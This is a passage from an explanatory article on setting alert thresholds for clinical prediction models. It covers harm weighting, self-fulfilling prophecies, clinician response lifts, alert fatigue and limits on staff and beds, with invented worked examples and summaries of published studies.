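Knowing how the action works can narrow the range. Reading a chart almost never kills anyone, so the top row is a safe assumption for an alert that prompts only a chart review. Details about the patients can also narrow it. Suppose the trial's patients fall into two equal groups, and the operation cuts deaths from 18 to 2 per 100 in one but raises them from 2 to 10 per 100 in the other. The operation must then have killed at least 8 per 100 in the second group, and can have killed at most 2 per 100 in the first.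 The hospital should operate only on the first group, which leaves little to dispute about the weights.

If the range stays wide, Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang choose the rule whose largest possible loss compared with an alternative is smallest. For the undivided trial, with double weight on deaths caused, operating could turn out up to 2 worse than not operating, and not operating up to 4 worse, so the cautious choice is to operate. With triple weight, operating could turn out up to 8 worse, and the choice reverses. The choice switches when a death caused counts about 2.3 times as much as a death not prevented. They applied their methods to right heart catheterization, in which a doctor threads a tube into the heart to measure pressures.

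A strong objection to asymmetric weights is that a patient who has to decide beforehand doesn't know whether the operation would save her or kill her. She does know that it lowers her risk of death from 10% to 6%. If a hospital refuses to operate because some patients, who can't be identified in advance, may die of the operation, it makes her less safe. Defenders of asymmetric weights can reply that doctors are responsible for what they do in a way they aren't for an illness, and that patients' trust depends on this. The reply has some force when an alert leads to treatment that the patient can't consent to, but if doctors can ask her, it is hard to see why their feelings about causing harm should outweigh her chance of survival.

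### When the response changes the record

Hospitals usually judge a model after launch by comparing its predictions with patients' outcomes, but by then the predictions have influenced those outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients and still look accurate afterwards.

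One of their examples concerns radiotherapy for people with advanced cancer. Fast-growing tumours shorten life, but they may also respond better to radiation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital gives radiotherapy to 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones, and that 60 of the patients with fast-growing tumours and 40 of those with slow-growing tumours die within six months. A model fitted to these patients correctly predicts a 60% risk of death for fast-growing tumours and 40% for slow-growing ones. Doctors then stop giving radiotherapy to patients whose predicted risk is above 50%, to spare them the burden of treatment. Without radiotherapy, 90 of the next 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months.

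The new policy has caused 30 deaths, yet the model's AUC has risen from 0.60 to 0.77, because patients with high predicted risks now die much more often than the others. A committee that looked only at the AUC would judge the policy a success. A calibration check would reveal a problem, since the model predicted that 60% of the high-risk patients would die and 90% did. But if the hospital responds by refitting the model to the new data, it will predict 90%, and withholding treatment will seem even more reasonable.

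Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model well calibrated both before and after launch is useless for making decisions. If doctors had changed patients' outcomes by acting on the predictions, those outcomes would no longer match the predictions. A hospital that installed the model to save lives therefore has little reason to be satisfied when calibration stays the same.

Successful alerts distort the record in the other direction. Suppose the invented ward's staff prevent 15 of the 33 deteriorations that the model flags at the 10% threshold. The record now shows 18 true positives and 92 false positives, and the positive predictive value drops from 30% to 16%. At an exchange rate of 1/9, net benefit falls from 24.4 to 7.8 per 1,000 patients, so the alerts appear to have lost two thirds of their value because they prevented deteriorations. Raising the threshold in response would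 remove alerts that had been helping patients, and refitting the model to these records would make it predict low risk for such patients.

The hospital can avoid this by running the model before launch, while nobody sees its predictions, and counting the outcomes. The alerts can't affect these four counts, but the counts go out of date as patients and treatments change. After launch, the hospital can withhold a random share of alerts and compare the two groups of patients. This measures the benefit of the alerts as well as the model's accuracy, and is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether the alerts help. On the invented ward, withholding one alert in ten would leave about 11 patients per 1,000 without a warning, including 3 cases. The hospital would therefore need tens of thousands of patients, or several partner hospitals, to learn much about *B*.

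## What changes when a clinician can ignore the alert?

The threshold *H*/(*H* + *B*) is right if every alert leads to action and nobody would have acted without one. In practice, clinicians dismiss many alerts and would have treated some of the flagged patients anyway. The alert adds only its response lift, which is the increase in the probability of action over usual care. If staff promptly treat 30% of deteriorating patients without a model and 80% when an alert arrives, the lift is 0.5, even though the alert log would record an 80% response rate.

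*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024) notes that designers often focus on predicting outcomes and leave out how a recommendation changes the human's decision. It models that change using what the decision-maker would do without a recommendation and whether they would comply with one. The same approach gives a more general threshold formula.

### The formula with response lifts

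Let *D*₁ be the response lift for cases and *D*₀ the response lift for non-cases. An alert also has an interruption cost, *c*, because someone has to stop and read it whether or not they then act. For a patient with predicted risk *p*, the alert is worth

$$p\,D_1 B - (1-p)\,D_0 H - c$$

This is zero at the threshold, so

$$t = \frac{D_0 H + c}{D_1 B + D_0 H}$$

This formula reduces to the original when both lifts are 1 and *c* is zero. It assumes that the predicted risks are calibrated, that the lifts depend only on whether the patient is a case, and that patients without an alert get the same care as they would without the model. The last assumption fails if staff start to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance.

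Suppose *B* is 9 and *H* is 1, which gave a threshold of 10% earlier. If the only harm of acting on a non-case is half an hour of wasted staff time, an alert that takes six minutes to read and assess has a *c* of 0.2. The table shows the threshold for several pairs of lifts. The last three columns apply the same values to the invented ward of 1,000 patients, with worth in units of *B*, the benefit of acting on one case.

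| *D*₁ | *D*₀ | *c* | Best threshold | Worth at 5% | Worth at 10% | Worth at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10% | 22.2 | **24.4** | 19.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 12% | 17.8 | **22.0** | 18.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 14% | 6.7 | **9.8** | 8.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20% | 0 | 2.4 | **2.9** |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5.5% | **17.8** | 16.5 | 11.9 |

If clinicians ignore alerts at random and interruptions impose no burden, the two lifts are equal and cancel out, so the threshold stays at 10%. The alerts do less good, but the same patients should have them. If interruptions do impose a burden, the threshold rises, because every alert adds the burden *c* but only alerts that change what someone does bring a benefit.

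The last two rows show why an override rate alone is little guide to what alerts are worth. At the 5% threshold, the ward has 40 true positives and 160 false positives. Clinicians with a lift of 0.2 for all patients take 40 extra actions, 8 of them for cases. Clinicians with a lift of 0.6 for cases and 0.1 for non-cases also take 40 extra actions, but 24 of them are for cases. If nobody would have acted without the alerts, both groups override 80% of them, yet the alerts are worth nothing in the first group and 17.8 in the second.

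### Why human review can raise or lower the threshold

A clinician who reliably rejects false alerts makes them cheap. A false positive then costs little more than the time to read it, and the hospital can afford more of them in order to find more cases. Review lowers the threshold below *H*/(*H* + *B*) when

$$D_1 - D_0 > \frac{c\,(B+H)}{B\,H}$$

With the values above, the right-hand side is 0.22. An alert therefore has to increase the rate of action by at least 22 percentage points more for cases than for non-cases before the review justifies a threshold below 10%. If reading an alert took three minutes instead of six, a gap of 11 points would be enough.

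Review moves some of the burden to the reviewer. In Yan and colleagues' palliative care example, having the patient's own doctors screen alerts spares the specialists but gives those doctors more alerts to read. In the formula, *D*₀ falls and *c* rises, so the threshold should fall only if the first change outweighs the second.

Clinicians also use their judgment before an alert, and this has the opposite effect on the threshold. If staff already treat most cases unprompted, an alert can lead them to treat few additional cases, so *D*₁ is small even if they follow every alert. A study from Quebec shows how much difference this can make.

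### Alerts compared with usual care

In *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, Taseen and Ethier (2021) tested whether alerts could increase goals-of-care discussions, in which doctors ask seriously ill patients what treatment they would want. They used records from two hospital sites in Sherbrooke and took a code status order, which states whether the patient wants resuscitation, as a sign that a discussion had taken place. They counted a hospital stay as a case if the patient died within a year of admission.

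Of 22,034 eligible stays in 2017 and 2018, 3,773 were cases. In 2,599 of those (69%), the patient already had a code status order without any alert, so an alert could lead to a new order in only the other 1,174. These patients were younger on average (68 versus 77) and much more often had planned admissions or were under the care of surgeons.

A standard decision curve assumes that a patient without an alert gets no action. Taseen and Ethier instead assumed that such a patient would get whatever care the records showed, and that every alert would produce an order. They compared four models. Three were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and these used 244, 12 and 4 predictors. The fourth was mHOMR, a published score with 9 predictors. Doctors' time was the main constraint, so they set each model's threshold to flag 10% of stays, about six a day.

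The counts of extra orders below are approximate and calculated from their published rates.

| Model | Positive predictive value | Extra orders for cases | Extra orders for non-cases | Alerts per extra case helped | Net benefit over usual care, per 1,000 stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 244 predictors | 63% | 400 | 360 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| 12 predictors | 50% | 260 | 420 | 8.4 | 2.0 |
| mHOMR | 48% | 210 | 450 | 10.7 | −1.1 |
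| 4 predictors | 44% | 200 | 500 | 10.9 | −2.5 |

Only two of the four models improved on usual care. The 12-predictor model and mHOMR are nearly identical by the usual measures of accuracy, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80 when each patient counts once, but one did better than usual care and the other did worse.

The best model flagged about 1,390 cases, but doctors had already written orders for nearly 1,000 of them. Even if doctors followed every alert, the lift would therefore be only about 0.29 for cases. It would be about 0.44 for non-cases, because a smaller share of them already had orders. With the exchange rate that Taseen and Ethier used, the threshold is 34% under the original formula and 44% under the formula with these lifts, before accounting for the burden of interruptions.

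A model can have a good positive predictive value and still be useless. Taseen and Ethier imagine a rule that flags exactly the patients who already have an order refusing resuscitation. Its positive predictive value would be about 43.5%, nearly as high as the 4-predictor model's, and every alert would be appropriate, but doctors would already have acted on the information in each one.

The same model can also be far more useful at one site than at another. In usual care, 62% of cases had an order at the first site and 81% did at the second. The best model had an AUC of 0.85 at both sites, but it needed 4.4 alerts to help one extra case at the first and 11 at the second. The 4-predictor model needed 8.8 and 114. At the second site, only 4 of that model's 456 alerts in a year were for cases without an order.

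The conclusion that only two models were worthwhile depends heavily on the exchange rate, which Taseen and Ethier inferred from practice. Doctors had written 2,599 orders for cases and 5,049 for non-cases, so Taseen and Ethier set the rate at 2,599/5,049, or 0.515. At that rate, the orders for non-cases exactly cancel the orders for cases, so the net benefit of usual care is zero by construction. This assumes that the 7,648 existing orders did no more good overall than writing none.

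If doctors' orders do more good than harm, the exchange rate must be lower than 0.515. On the counts above, mHOMR beats usual care once the rate falls below about 0.46, and the 4-predictor model does once it falls below about 0.41. Taseen and Ethier say that patients have little to lose from a routine discussion, and that doctors may overestimate how much time one takes. At an exchange rate of 1/4, all four models would be worthwhile, though their ranking would be the same. The conclusion about which model is best is therefore much firmer than the conclusion that two of the others are useless.

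Assuming that doctors would obey every alert overstates the benefit of all four models. If doctors ignored half the alerts at random, it would take twice as many alerts, or 11 to 22, to help each extra case. If they obeyed every alert, even sending alerts to a random 10% of stays would produce about 117 extra orders for cases, more than half as many as the 4-predictor model. Taseen and Ethier included random alerts in their analysis to show this side effect of the assumption. Their method also understates the benefit of alerts in one respect. It counts an order at any time during the stay as usual care, so it ignores the benefit of an alert that moves a discussion from the tenth day to the second.

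### How clinicians respond to deployed models

To measure a response lift, researchers have to compare similar patients with and without the alert. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. A model estimated each patient's risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. In the 596 of 7,732 visits where the risk was 2% or more, the software randomly chose whether the clinician saw a pop-up suggesting a risk assessment or only a small icon in the patient's record.

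Clinicians chose to assess the patient after 42% of the pop-ups and 4% of the icons, so the clicks alone would suggest that the pop-up raised the assessment rate by 38 percentage points. But the notes showed an assessment in only 22% of visits with a pop-up, because about half of the clinicians who clicked that they would do one never documented it. The documented rate was 4% with the icon, and 8% in the same clinics a year earlier among patients with similar predicted risks. The pop-up therefore raised the documented rate by about 18 percentage points compared with the icon, or 14 compared with the previous year.

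The pop-up also interrupts people, while the icon barely does. Every 100 pop-ups produced about 18 extra documented assessments, so the pop-up is the better design if one assessment is worth more than 5.5 interruptions. A hospital could also use both, showing an icon at moderate risk and a pop-up at high risk.

The trial could not separate *D*₁ from *D*₀, because the records showed no suicide attempt in the 30 days after any of the visits. The predicted risks averaged more than 3% and added up to about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. The records may have missed attempts treated elsewhere, but the model probably greatly overestimated risk in these clinics. If there really were no cases, the trial measured only the lift for non-cases.

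Two Korean studies of the DeepCARS software show how hard it is to learn about the effect of alerts without randomization. DeepCARS uses four routine vital signs to score a ward patient's risk of cardiac arrest from 0 to 100. In Jang, Yoo and colleagues (2025), *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients*, 830 patients at a hospital in Busan reached the alert threshold of 91 during a national shortage of doctors. Doctors acted on the alert for 58.9% of these patients by transferring them to intensive care, consulting a specialist or formally agreeing to forgo life-sustaining treatment. The patients whose doctors acted died far more often than the others.

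This suggests that doctors were good at telling which alerts mattered. But some of the difference arises because the study counted decisions to forgo treatment as action, and 65.5% of the patients with such decisions died. The study also does not show what the doctors would have done without the alerts, so the 58.9% rate of action does not measure how much the alerts increased action.

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern at a hospital in Incheon. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of 2,906 patients (48.4%) within 24 hours of an alert. Of these, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the patients staff did not reassess or treat in that time. Park and colleagues excluded patients with do-not-resuscitate orders, who probably account for many of the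 deaths in Busan.

The Incheon result may show that responding to alerts saves lives, but clinicians, rather than chance, decided who was in each group. Patients whose hearts stopped before anyone could respond were probably counted in the no-response group, which would make responding look more protective than it was. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes DeepCARS. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a stronger test, a trial across several hospitals that randomizes when the alerts start.

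The Busan data also cast doubt on the assumption that lifts depend only on whether a patient is a case. Jang and colleagues' figures imply that doctors acted on about 74% of patients scoring 94 or more, but only about 44% of those scoring 91 to 93. A hospital considering a lower threshold should therefore use the lifts for patients near the threshold. The average lift over all alerts will usually be too high, because it includes obviously sick patients who would have an alert at any threshold.

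### Measuring the effect of an alert directly

Hospitals can sometimes test a threshold without estimating the lifts. The Hospitalist describes a Stanford study of 9,938 patients and the Epic Deterioration Index, a widely used warning score that triggered an alert at 65. The study used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just below a cut-off with patients just above it. Someone with a score of 64 is almost as sick as someone with 65, so a sudden difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alert. This design measures the alert's effect near the threshold, where the hospital needs it to decide whether to move the threshold, but doesn't measure the effect on patients with much higher scores.

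A randomized trial can measure the overall effect of an alert on patient outcomes. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, in which software read patients' electrocardiograms and warned physicians about those at high risk of death. The trial met its primary outcome. That result accounts for ignored alerts, because patients whose physicians dismissed the warning still count in the alert group.

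If researchers also record what clinicians do, they can work out the average benefit of the actions the alerts caused. Suppose randomized alerts raise the share of patients treated by 20 percentage points and lower mortality by 1 point. Each extra treatment then prevented an average of 0.05 deaths, provided the alerts affected deaths only through treatment. This average applies to patients whose treatment changed because of the alert, who are the patients that matter for *B*.

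Relative figures are less useful for this purpose. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports that alerts about declining health made patients 43% more likely to have their care escalated. That is an increase of about 2 percentage points if staff would have escalated care for 5% of such patients anyway, but about 17 points if they would have done so for 40%.

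### When false alarms affect later patients

So far we have assumed that the lifts are fixed. If clinicians respond less as false alarms accumulate, each false alarm also harms later patients, because it makes clinicians less likely to act on those patients' alerts.

Suppose that on the invented ward both lifts would be 0.8 with no false alerts, and that each false alert per 1,000 patients lowers them by 0.3 percentage points. *B* stays at 9, *H* at 1 and *c* at 0.2.

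| Threshold | False alerts | Lift | Worth if the lift stayed at 0.57 | Worth with the falling lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 160 | 0.32 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 77 | 0.57 | **11.5** | 11.5 |
| 20% | 23 | 0.73 | 10.1 | **13.2** |

If a hospital raised its alert threshold from 10% to 20%, staff would be more responsive to the remaining alerts, and the alerts would be worth more in total. The hospital would see no reason to make this change if it measured a lift of 0.57 at 10% and assumed it would be the same at any threshold.

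This extra harm can go into the formula as a fatigue cost, *f*, for each false alert:

$$t = \frac{D_0 H + f + c}{D_1 B + D_0 H + f}$$

At the 20% threshold, the ward's alerts would be worth 175 on this scale if staff obeyed them all and *c* were zero. One more false alert reduces the share that staff obey by 0.3 percentage points, so *f* is about 0.5, more than twice the harm from the interruption. The formula then gives a threshold of 19%, so 20% is about right. The hospital has to find the threshold by trial and error because *f* depends on it.

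### How strong the evidence for alert fatigue is

Override rates are high but vary widely. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Newer machine-learning systems can do better. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reports that one such system sent alerts for 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions and doctors accepted 56.55% of them. However, the study had no comparison group, and the system's alerts often asked only for a missing diagnosis, which is easier to accept than a change of treatment.

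High override rates don't prove that clinicians are tired of alerts. Clinicians may be correctly rejecting bad alerts that they would also have rejected on their first day. Evidence of fatigue has to show that their responses change as they are exposed to more alerts.

Ancker and colleagues studied how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York responded to 1.27 million reminders about vaccines, tests and similar care between 2010 and 2013. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient.

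If additional reminders cause the 30% drop in acceptance, going from three reminders per visit to four would reduce the total number that clinicians accept by about 7%, because the number of reminders would be multiplied by 1.33 and the acceptance rate by 0.7. The typical clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders per visit.

However, low acceptance may itself cause some of the reminders and repeats, because a clinician who ignores a vaccine reminder will probably see it again at the patient's next visit. Other results are also hard to explain by exhaustion alone. Acceptance was no lower among clinicians with more patients or more visits, and it did not decline over time for six newly introduced reminders. Ancker and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no relation between the number of alerts and the share overridden, but also a study in which responses to alerts about clinical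 trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

The best direct observations are of bedside monitors, which use no prediction model and sound an alarm when a measurement such as heart rate crosses a limit. In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Only 12.9% of alarms about a patient's condition called for any action in intensive care, and only 1.0% did on the ward. The researchers then timed how long nurses outside the room took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm.

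| Alarms needing no action, same patient, previous two hours | Modelled response time, ward | Modelled response time, intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 7.7 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 11.5 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| 80 or more | 15.6 minutes | 8.5 minutes |

The slowest responses account for much of the effect on the ward. After 80 or more such alarms, a quarter of responses took nearly an hour or longer, while after fewer than 30, the slowest quarter took about 18 minutes or longer. The median response was slightly faster after 80 or more alarms (8.3 minutes) than after fewer than 30 (9.8 minutes). The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how sick the patients were. A nurse may also have had a good reason to respond slowly, such as having learned that one restless child's sensor kept slipping.

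A larger study by Bonafide and colleagues in 2017 found signs of both filtering and tiredness. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes to respond to others, and their response time rose by 15% with each hour of a shift. The researchers suggested that years of exposure to useless alarms may matter more than exposure in the previous few hours. If so, a hospital that cuts false alarms may wait a long time for the benefit.

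None of these studies shows how much fatigue lowers *D*₁, the lift for cases. Because 99% of ward alarms need no action, most of the slower responses are to non-cases, where delay may do no harm. The hospital needs to know whether staff also become slower to help patients who are deteriorating.

Studies of deployed prediction models often assume alert fatigue without measuring it. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle and colleagues calculate about 24 false alerts for each true one and call this probably unsustainable, but they did not observe how anyone responded. *Association of an HIV-Prediction Model with Uptake of Preexposure Prophylaxis* reports that adding a model to existing alerts led to more prescriptions of preventive drugs and almost eight times as many alerts. It describes the effect of fatigue on patient care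 as unclear.

Some designers set a limit on false alerts instead of estimating alert fatigue. In *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden*, Zhao (2026) chose thresholds for warnings of low blood pressure during surgery to catch as many episodes as possible with at most 0.10, 0.25 or 0.50 false alerts an hour. A limit is simple to explain and monitor, but whoever sets it is still guessing how many false alerts staff can tolerate.

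Interviews suggest why hospitals often choose low thresholds despite these concerns. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, people who oversee alerts said that quality and safety leaders worry most about an alert that fails to appear. Clinicians said that they had lost trust in the alerts because too many were false, and that they ended up overriding most of them, including appropriate ones.

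If clinicians' response rates fall at lower thresholds as much as they do in the invented example, even a leader who cares only about missed cases should reject the lowest threshold. At 5%, the ward's alerts flag 40 cases but lead to extra action for only about 13. At 10%, they flag 33 cases and lead to extra action for 19, and at 20%, they flag 22 and lead to extra action for 16.

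## What changes when there are too few staff or beds?

Staff may not have the time or beds to act on every alert. On the invented ward of 1,000 patients, the 10% threshold produces 110 alerts. Suppose each alert requires a full work-up by a doctor, and the doctors have time for only 45. Since 45 patients have a predicted risk of 20% or more, the best threshold is then 20%, even though the benefit of acting on a case (*B*) is still 9 and the harm of acting on a non-case (*H*) is 1.

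### A limit on actions works like a price

The limit can go into the formula as a price, *L*, that the hospital pays for every work-up, on the same scale as *B* and *H*. For a patient with predicted risk *p*, a work-up then gains

$$pB - (1-p)H - L$$

This is zero at the threshold, so

$$t = \frac{H + L}{B + H}$$

*L* should be the lowest value at which the doctors can see everybody who still qualifies. With *B* at 9 and *H* at 1, a threshold of 20% means (1 + *L*)/10 is 0.2, so *L* is 1. If the doctors had time for all 110 patients, *L* would be zero and the threshold would go back to 10%.

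*L* is the benefit the next patient in line loses because other people have taken all the places. With a risk just under 20%, she would gain 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 from a work-up. A false positive on this ward therefore counts as a harm of 2, made up of 1 for the direct harm and 1 for the place it takes from her. A true positive also takes up a place, so its value falls from 9 to 8. The exchange rate rises from 1/9 to 2/8, which corresponds to a 20% threshold.

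Economists call *L* a shadow price. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) derives a more general rule, in which people get treatment if its benefit to them exceeds its cost multiplied by the shadow price of the budget. On the invented ward, *L* should be doubled for a patient whose work-up would take twice as long as usual, which puts her threshold at 30%. For programmes that must treat a minimum number of people, the paper adds another shadow price, which works like a subsidy and lowers the threshold.

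The formula should count staff time only once. If *H* already includes the half hour that a doctor wastes on a non-case, a separate estimate of *L* based on the value of the doctor's other work would count it twice. If clinicians dismiss some alerts, the hospital can send more than 45, because only the extra actions that alerts cause (the response lift) use up extra places.

The benefit that other patients lose when a doctor spends time on a flagged patient also changes from shift to shift. It drops to zero when enough doctors are on duty, and a hospital that keeps the 20% threshold on those shifts gives up 5 of the 24.4 net true positives per 1,000 patients that it could have had.

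All this assumes that the places go to the patients at highest risk. Suppose the ward keeps its 10% threshold, and the doctors work through the 110 alerts in the order they arrive but only have time for 45. If arrival has nothing to do with risk, they see about 13.5 of the 33 cases and 31.5 of the 77 non-cases. That is worth 10 true positives, compared with 19.4 if they see the 45 riskiest patients. A hospital that can't sort its alerts by risk therefore needs the higher threshold, which limits alerts to the riskiest patients.

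### Three intensive care beds

Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, define realized net benefit as the net benefit a hospital can achieve with the resources it has. On the invented ward with 45 places, realized net benefit is 19.4 or 10 true positives per 1,000 patients instead of 24.4, depending on how the doctors choose whom to see.

Singh and colleagues work through four cases, using a hypothetical model that guides admission to intensive care. They distinguish an absolute constraint, such as having only three free beds, from a relative one, where the hospital can add beds at a cost, for example by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk. The absolute constraint lowers realized net benefit. Converting beds recovers part of the loss, but false positives then carry a higher penalty.

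An invented example shows why. Five ward patients have predicted risks of 70%, 60%, 50%, 45% and 15%, and *B* and *H* are still 9 and 1. Intensive care would benefit them by 6, 5, 4, 3.5 and 0.5, or 19 in all. With three beds, the hospital admits the first three patients, for a total benefit of 15. Suppose it can also convert surgical beds, each of which does a harm of 2 by postponing an operation. The threshold for a converted bed is (1 + 2)/10, or 30%, so the fourth patient gets one and the fifth does not. The total benefit rises to 16.5. A false positive in a converted bed cancels 3/7 of a true positive instead of 1/9, because admitting either patient also postpones an operation.

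A relative constraint puts a ceiling on *L*, the price of a bed. With only three beds, the price is at least 3.5, the gain that the fourth patient misses. If the hospital can convert more beds for 2 each, the price can't go above 2. Managers who believe they face an absolute limit should therefore ask what the next bed would cost, because they can usually add one at a finite cost.

Beds differ from work-ups in that patients occupy them for different lengths of time. Escobar and researchers at Columbia University used records from 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California to estimate the potential benefit of moving patients to intensive care early, when a risk score predicts they will deteriorate. Patients who go to intensive care unexpectedly from a ward die more often and stay longer than those admitted directly. Early transfers might help individual patients but could also crowd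 the unit.

Whether alerts congest intensive care depends partly on how many are false positives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early transfer takes two days in intensive care, while a case left on the ward later needs four days there. An alert about a case then frees two bed-days, and an alert about a non-case uses two. If a bed-day is worth 0.5, the benefit *B* rises from 9 to 10 and the harm *H* from 1 to 2, so the threshold, *H*/(*B* + *H*), is 2/12, or 17%. Counting the two days each transfer uses, but not the days it saves, would give 20%.

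### Unfilled places and crowding out

Patients can often get a place without an alert, either by asking for an appointment themselves or because a nurse calls a doctor to see them. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* works out the best alert threshold in this situation.

In its example, 100 people each have a probability of 0.1 of requesting a service, such as follow-up screening, and an alert raises this to 0.6. Their true risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model ranks people perfectly by risk. If there are more requests than places, the places are given out at random. The table shows how many true positives get a place on average, calculated from these assumptions.

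| Share flagged | Requests | Average risk of those requesting | True positives served, 10 places | True positives served, 40 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Top 20% | 20 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| Top 30% | 25 | 0.71 | **7.1** | 17.8 |
| Top 40% | 30 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 21.0 |
| Top 60% | 40 | 0.65 | 6.5 | **26.0** |
| Everyone | 60 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

With 40 places, flagging the top 40% brings in 30 requests (24 from flagged people and 6 from the rest), so 10 places stay empty. Flagging the top 60% brings in 40 requests, which fills every place. Flagging more than that would only add lower-risk people who compete with higher-risk people for the same places.

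With 10 places, the people who ask without an alert would fill every place even if the hospital flagged nobody. But they are a random selection, with an average risk of 0.5. Alerts add higher-risk people to the pool from which the 10 are picked at random, so the average risk of those picked rises until about 30% of people have been flagged. After that, each newly flagged person is at lower risk than the average person asking, and tends to take a place from someone who needs it more.

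In general, the hospital should flag the larger of two groups. The first is the group whose alerts make the average risk of a request as high as possible, here the top 29%. The second is the group just large enough to fill all the places. With fewer than about 25 places, the first group is larger, so making places scarcer no longer raises the threshold. Under the price formula, the threshold keeps rising, because the formula assumes that nobody gets a place without an alert. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* also finds that, if this assumption is true, the hospital should flag just enough people to fill its places.

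The number of people to flag also depends on who asks for a place unprompted. If they are mostly worried people at low risk, the hospital should flag more of the others, so that the worried take a smaller share of the places. If the sickest people tend to ask anyway, the hospital can flag fewer people.

The table also shows that the exact threshold hardly matters when places are very scarce. With 10 places, flagging 20% or 40% instead of 30% loses only about 0.1 of 7.1 true positives. Sending no alerts because the clinic is already full would be a serious error, losing 2.1 true positives.

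### What if staff sort the requests?

Choosing patients by chance is realistic for an online booking system or a first-come, first-served queue, and some services do it out of fairness. On a ward, though, a doctor with three calls waiting will usually go to the sickest patient first.

In the 100-person example, giving all 10 places to the highest-risk people who request one raises true positives from 7.1 to 9.2. Ranking requests by risk therefore helps far more than moving the threshold ten points in either direction. It also makes a low threshold safe, because low-risk requests no longer take places from people at higher risk.

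The researchers simulated services that reserve some places for the highest scores and allocate the rest at random. The best threshold fell as the reserved share grew, and when staff sorted every request, it was sometimes best to flag everyone. The threshold calculated for random allocation was still close to the best one over most of the range, so it is a reasonable choice for a hospital that doesn't know how its staff choose among requests.

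Flagging everyone can score best only because the researchers count the true positives who get the service. They treat a false positive as harmful only if it takes a place that a case could have used. On the invented ward, with time for 200 work-ups, the 5% threshold would score better on this measure, because it finds 40 true positives rather than 33. But at an exchange rate of 1/9, the extra needless work-ups outweigh the extra cases. A hospital that uses the rule should treat *H*/(*H* + *B*) as the minimum threshold and leave places empty rather than fill them with patients whose risk is below it.

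### A sepsis team with limited time

*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* also applies the rule to records of 85,160 patient encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. In the simulation, a physician assistant covers 200 patients during an eight-hour shift and has time to check 10 to 100 of them. The assistant checks a patient with probability 0.6 if there is an alert and 0.1 if there isn't. The researchers repeatedly drew 200 patients at random, applied different thresholds, and counted how many of the patients the assistant checked were about to develop sepsis.

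Two fixed thresholds, which flagged the top 20% and the top 40% of patients, lost up to 40% of the true positives achievable with the best threshold. When time is short, the best policy is to flag about 5% or 8% of patients, depending on the model. That is 9 or 16 people on a shift, instead of the 40 or 80 flagged by the fixed thresholds. To make up a 40% loss while keeping a fixed threshold, the hospital would need to do about 67% more checks.

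The 40% is the largest gap the researchers found, and it depends on the fixed thresholds they chose to represent a hospital that wants a minimum sensitivity. A hospital that already flags only 8% of patients would have much less to gain. The researchers based the probabilities of a check on discussions with a clinical collaborator and used the same ones for patients with and without sepsis. If the assistant can quickly dismiss an obvious false alarm from the chart, false positives crowd out fewer cases than in the simulation.

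The researchers also compared two models, each at its own best threshold. The second version of Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.826, and the researchers' own XGBoost model had 0.806. But when the assistant could make only 10 to 30 checks, the XGBoost model led to more true positives than Epic's, by 13.1% on average and 22.8% at best. AUC covers every possible threshold, including those that would flag half the hospital's patients, whereas the XGBoost model was better over the range that a busy assistant would use.

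This is the same problem as with net benefit curves that cross, except that here staff time determines which part of the curve matters. The researchers propose an "operational AUC", which averages the true positives served over the capacities a hospital expects, using the best threshold for each capacity. It was 0.39 for the XGBoost model and 0.34 for Epic's over the low-capacity range. To calculate it, a hospital needs to know how often staff respond with and without alerts, and many hospitals don't have this information.

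### Writing down what a model must achieve

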